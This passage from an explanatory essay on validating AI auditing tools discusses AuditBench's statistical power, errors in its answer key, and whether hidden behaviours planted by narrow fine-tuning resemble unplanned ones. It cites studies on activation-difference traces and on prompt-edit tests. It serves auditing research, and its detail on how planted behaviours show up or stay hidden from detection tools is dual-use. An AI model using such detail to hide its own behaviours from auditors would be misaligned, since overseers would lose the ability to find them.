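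That would be fairly strong evidence if it were the only comparison. But testing 12 tools on 56 models gives 672 comparisons, and up to ten could look this extreme by chance even if no tool had any effect. The researchers picked this one as an illustration. They had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, including a filter on the sparse autoencoder's output. Some tools still clearly help on this model, because three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

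Running the agent ten times as often would give more precise estimates for this model. If the proportions stayed the same, the intervals would shrink to 3–11% and 42–58%. But the extra runs would not show whether sparse autoencoders help with other behaviours or other models.

Suppose a tool's true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A validator tests $M$ models, with $R$ runs each with the tool and $R$ without. If success rates are near 50%, where run-to-run noise is greatest, the standard error of the average effect is about

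$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \frac{0.5}{MR}}$$

Increasing $R$ shrinks only the second term. The table uses a made-up $\sigma$ of 25 percentage points:

| Models | Runs per model, with and without the tool | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 8.2 points |
| 14 | 160 | 6.8 points |
| 14 | Unlimited | 6.7 points |
| 56 | 4 | 5.8 points |
| 56 | 16 | 4.1 points |

Four runs on each of 56 models give a better estimate than unlimited runs on 14. Tools that use internals raised success by 6.7 points on the easiest models, but that group has only 14 models. If effects vary as much as in this example, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance. AuditBench reports results for every model, so a validator can calculate how much the effects actually vary.

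The 56 models share 14 behaviours, so a claim about hidden behaviours in general has a sample size of 14 rather than 56. The main results all come from one base model, so they can't show whether a tool's effect carries over to other base models.

### Checking the answer key

Label errors can occur here in both directions. One is that the planted behaviour may be too weak to count as a correct answer, in which case an auditor who misses it may not have made a mistake. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reused seven of the smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, after filtering them by how clearly each one showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen. The larger Llama models behind AuditBench's main results all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did.

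Training can also add behaviours that are missing from the answer key. An error in AuditBench's original training data taught some models to write the user's reply after their own answer. This happened in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts. An agent that reported only this behaviour would have failed despite being right about the model. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. They did not remove Llama's existing quirks, which can cause the same problem.

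### Do planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones?

Developers want to find behaviours that nobody planted. Planting a behaviour usually involves *narrow fine-tuning*, further training on examples about one subject. A tool may then detect signs of this training that would be absent if the behaviour were unplanned.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed how strong these signs can be. They ran 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning data through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the averages into words. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the differences to the model's activations while it answered ordinary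 questions made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

An agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the results identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the traces that fine-tuning leaves. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

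A tool may therefore score well on narrowly trained models because of how the behaviour was planted. This is another case of unrepresentative test models, which AuditBench lists among its limitations. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated training data. When they used as much unrelated data as planting data, the trace mostly disappeared and the agents mostly failed, though some models also learned the planted facts less well.

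Szablewski and colleagues found this remedy less reliable. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. Because some of the earlier improvement may have come from weaker planted behaviours, they adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated data made little difference in four of eight comparisons, made the behaviour harder for activation oracles to detect in two, and easier in two.

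Tool success still varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from one behaviour to the next. Shuffling the training data for one behaviour barely changed the scores, so luck in training is unlikely to explain this variation. The behaviours were usually hardest to detect when the researchers built them into the model's original training data. They were also hard to detect in models trained to imitate the answers of another model with the planted behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. AuditBench did not match the strength of behaviours across training methods, so differences in strength could partly explain why some of its models were harder than others.

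Planting a hidden behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words, worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Those 19 models cover only three behaviours, so the correlation needs checking on more behaviours.

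Tests on unplanned behaviours avoid both problems, but researchers must first establish the right answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) by editing prompts and sampling new responses. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short code snippet in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

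They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, gave no improvement over reading the transcript. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The tools' outputs usually contained references to both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For one of the tools, a judge found such a statement in only 0.6% of cases where the edit mattered. A more careful reader would have found little useful evidence, so this looks more like a failure of the tools than of the agents using them.

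Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to audit because narrow fine-tuning puts a concept into the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can then look for whatever seems out of place, whereas the cause of an unplanned behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

However, their test also involved predicting the effect of an edit, whereas AuditBench involves discovering a behaviour, and tools could be good at one task and bad at the other. Running the prediction task on AuditBench's models would separate the two explanations. If the tools helped there, the difference in results would be due to how the behaviours arose; if they didn't, the difference in task would be the more likely reason.
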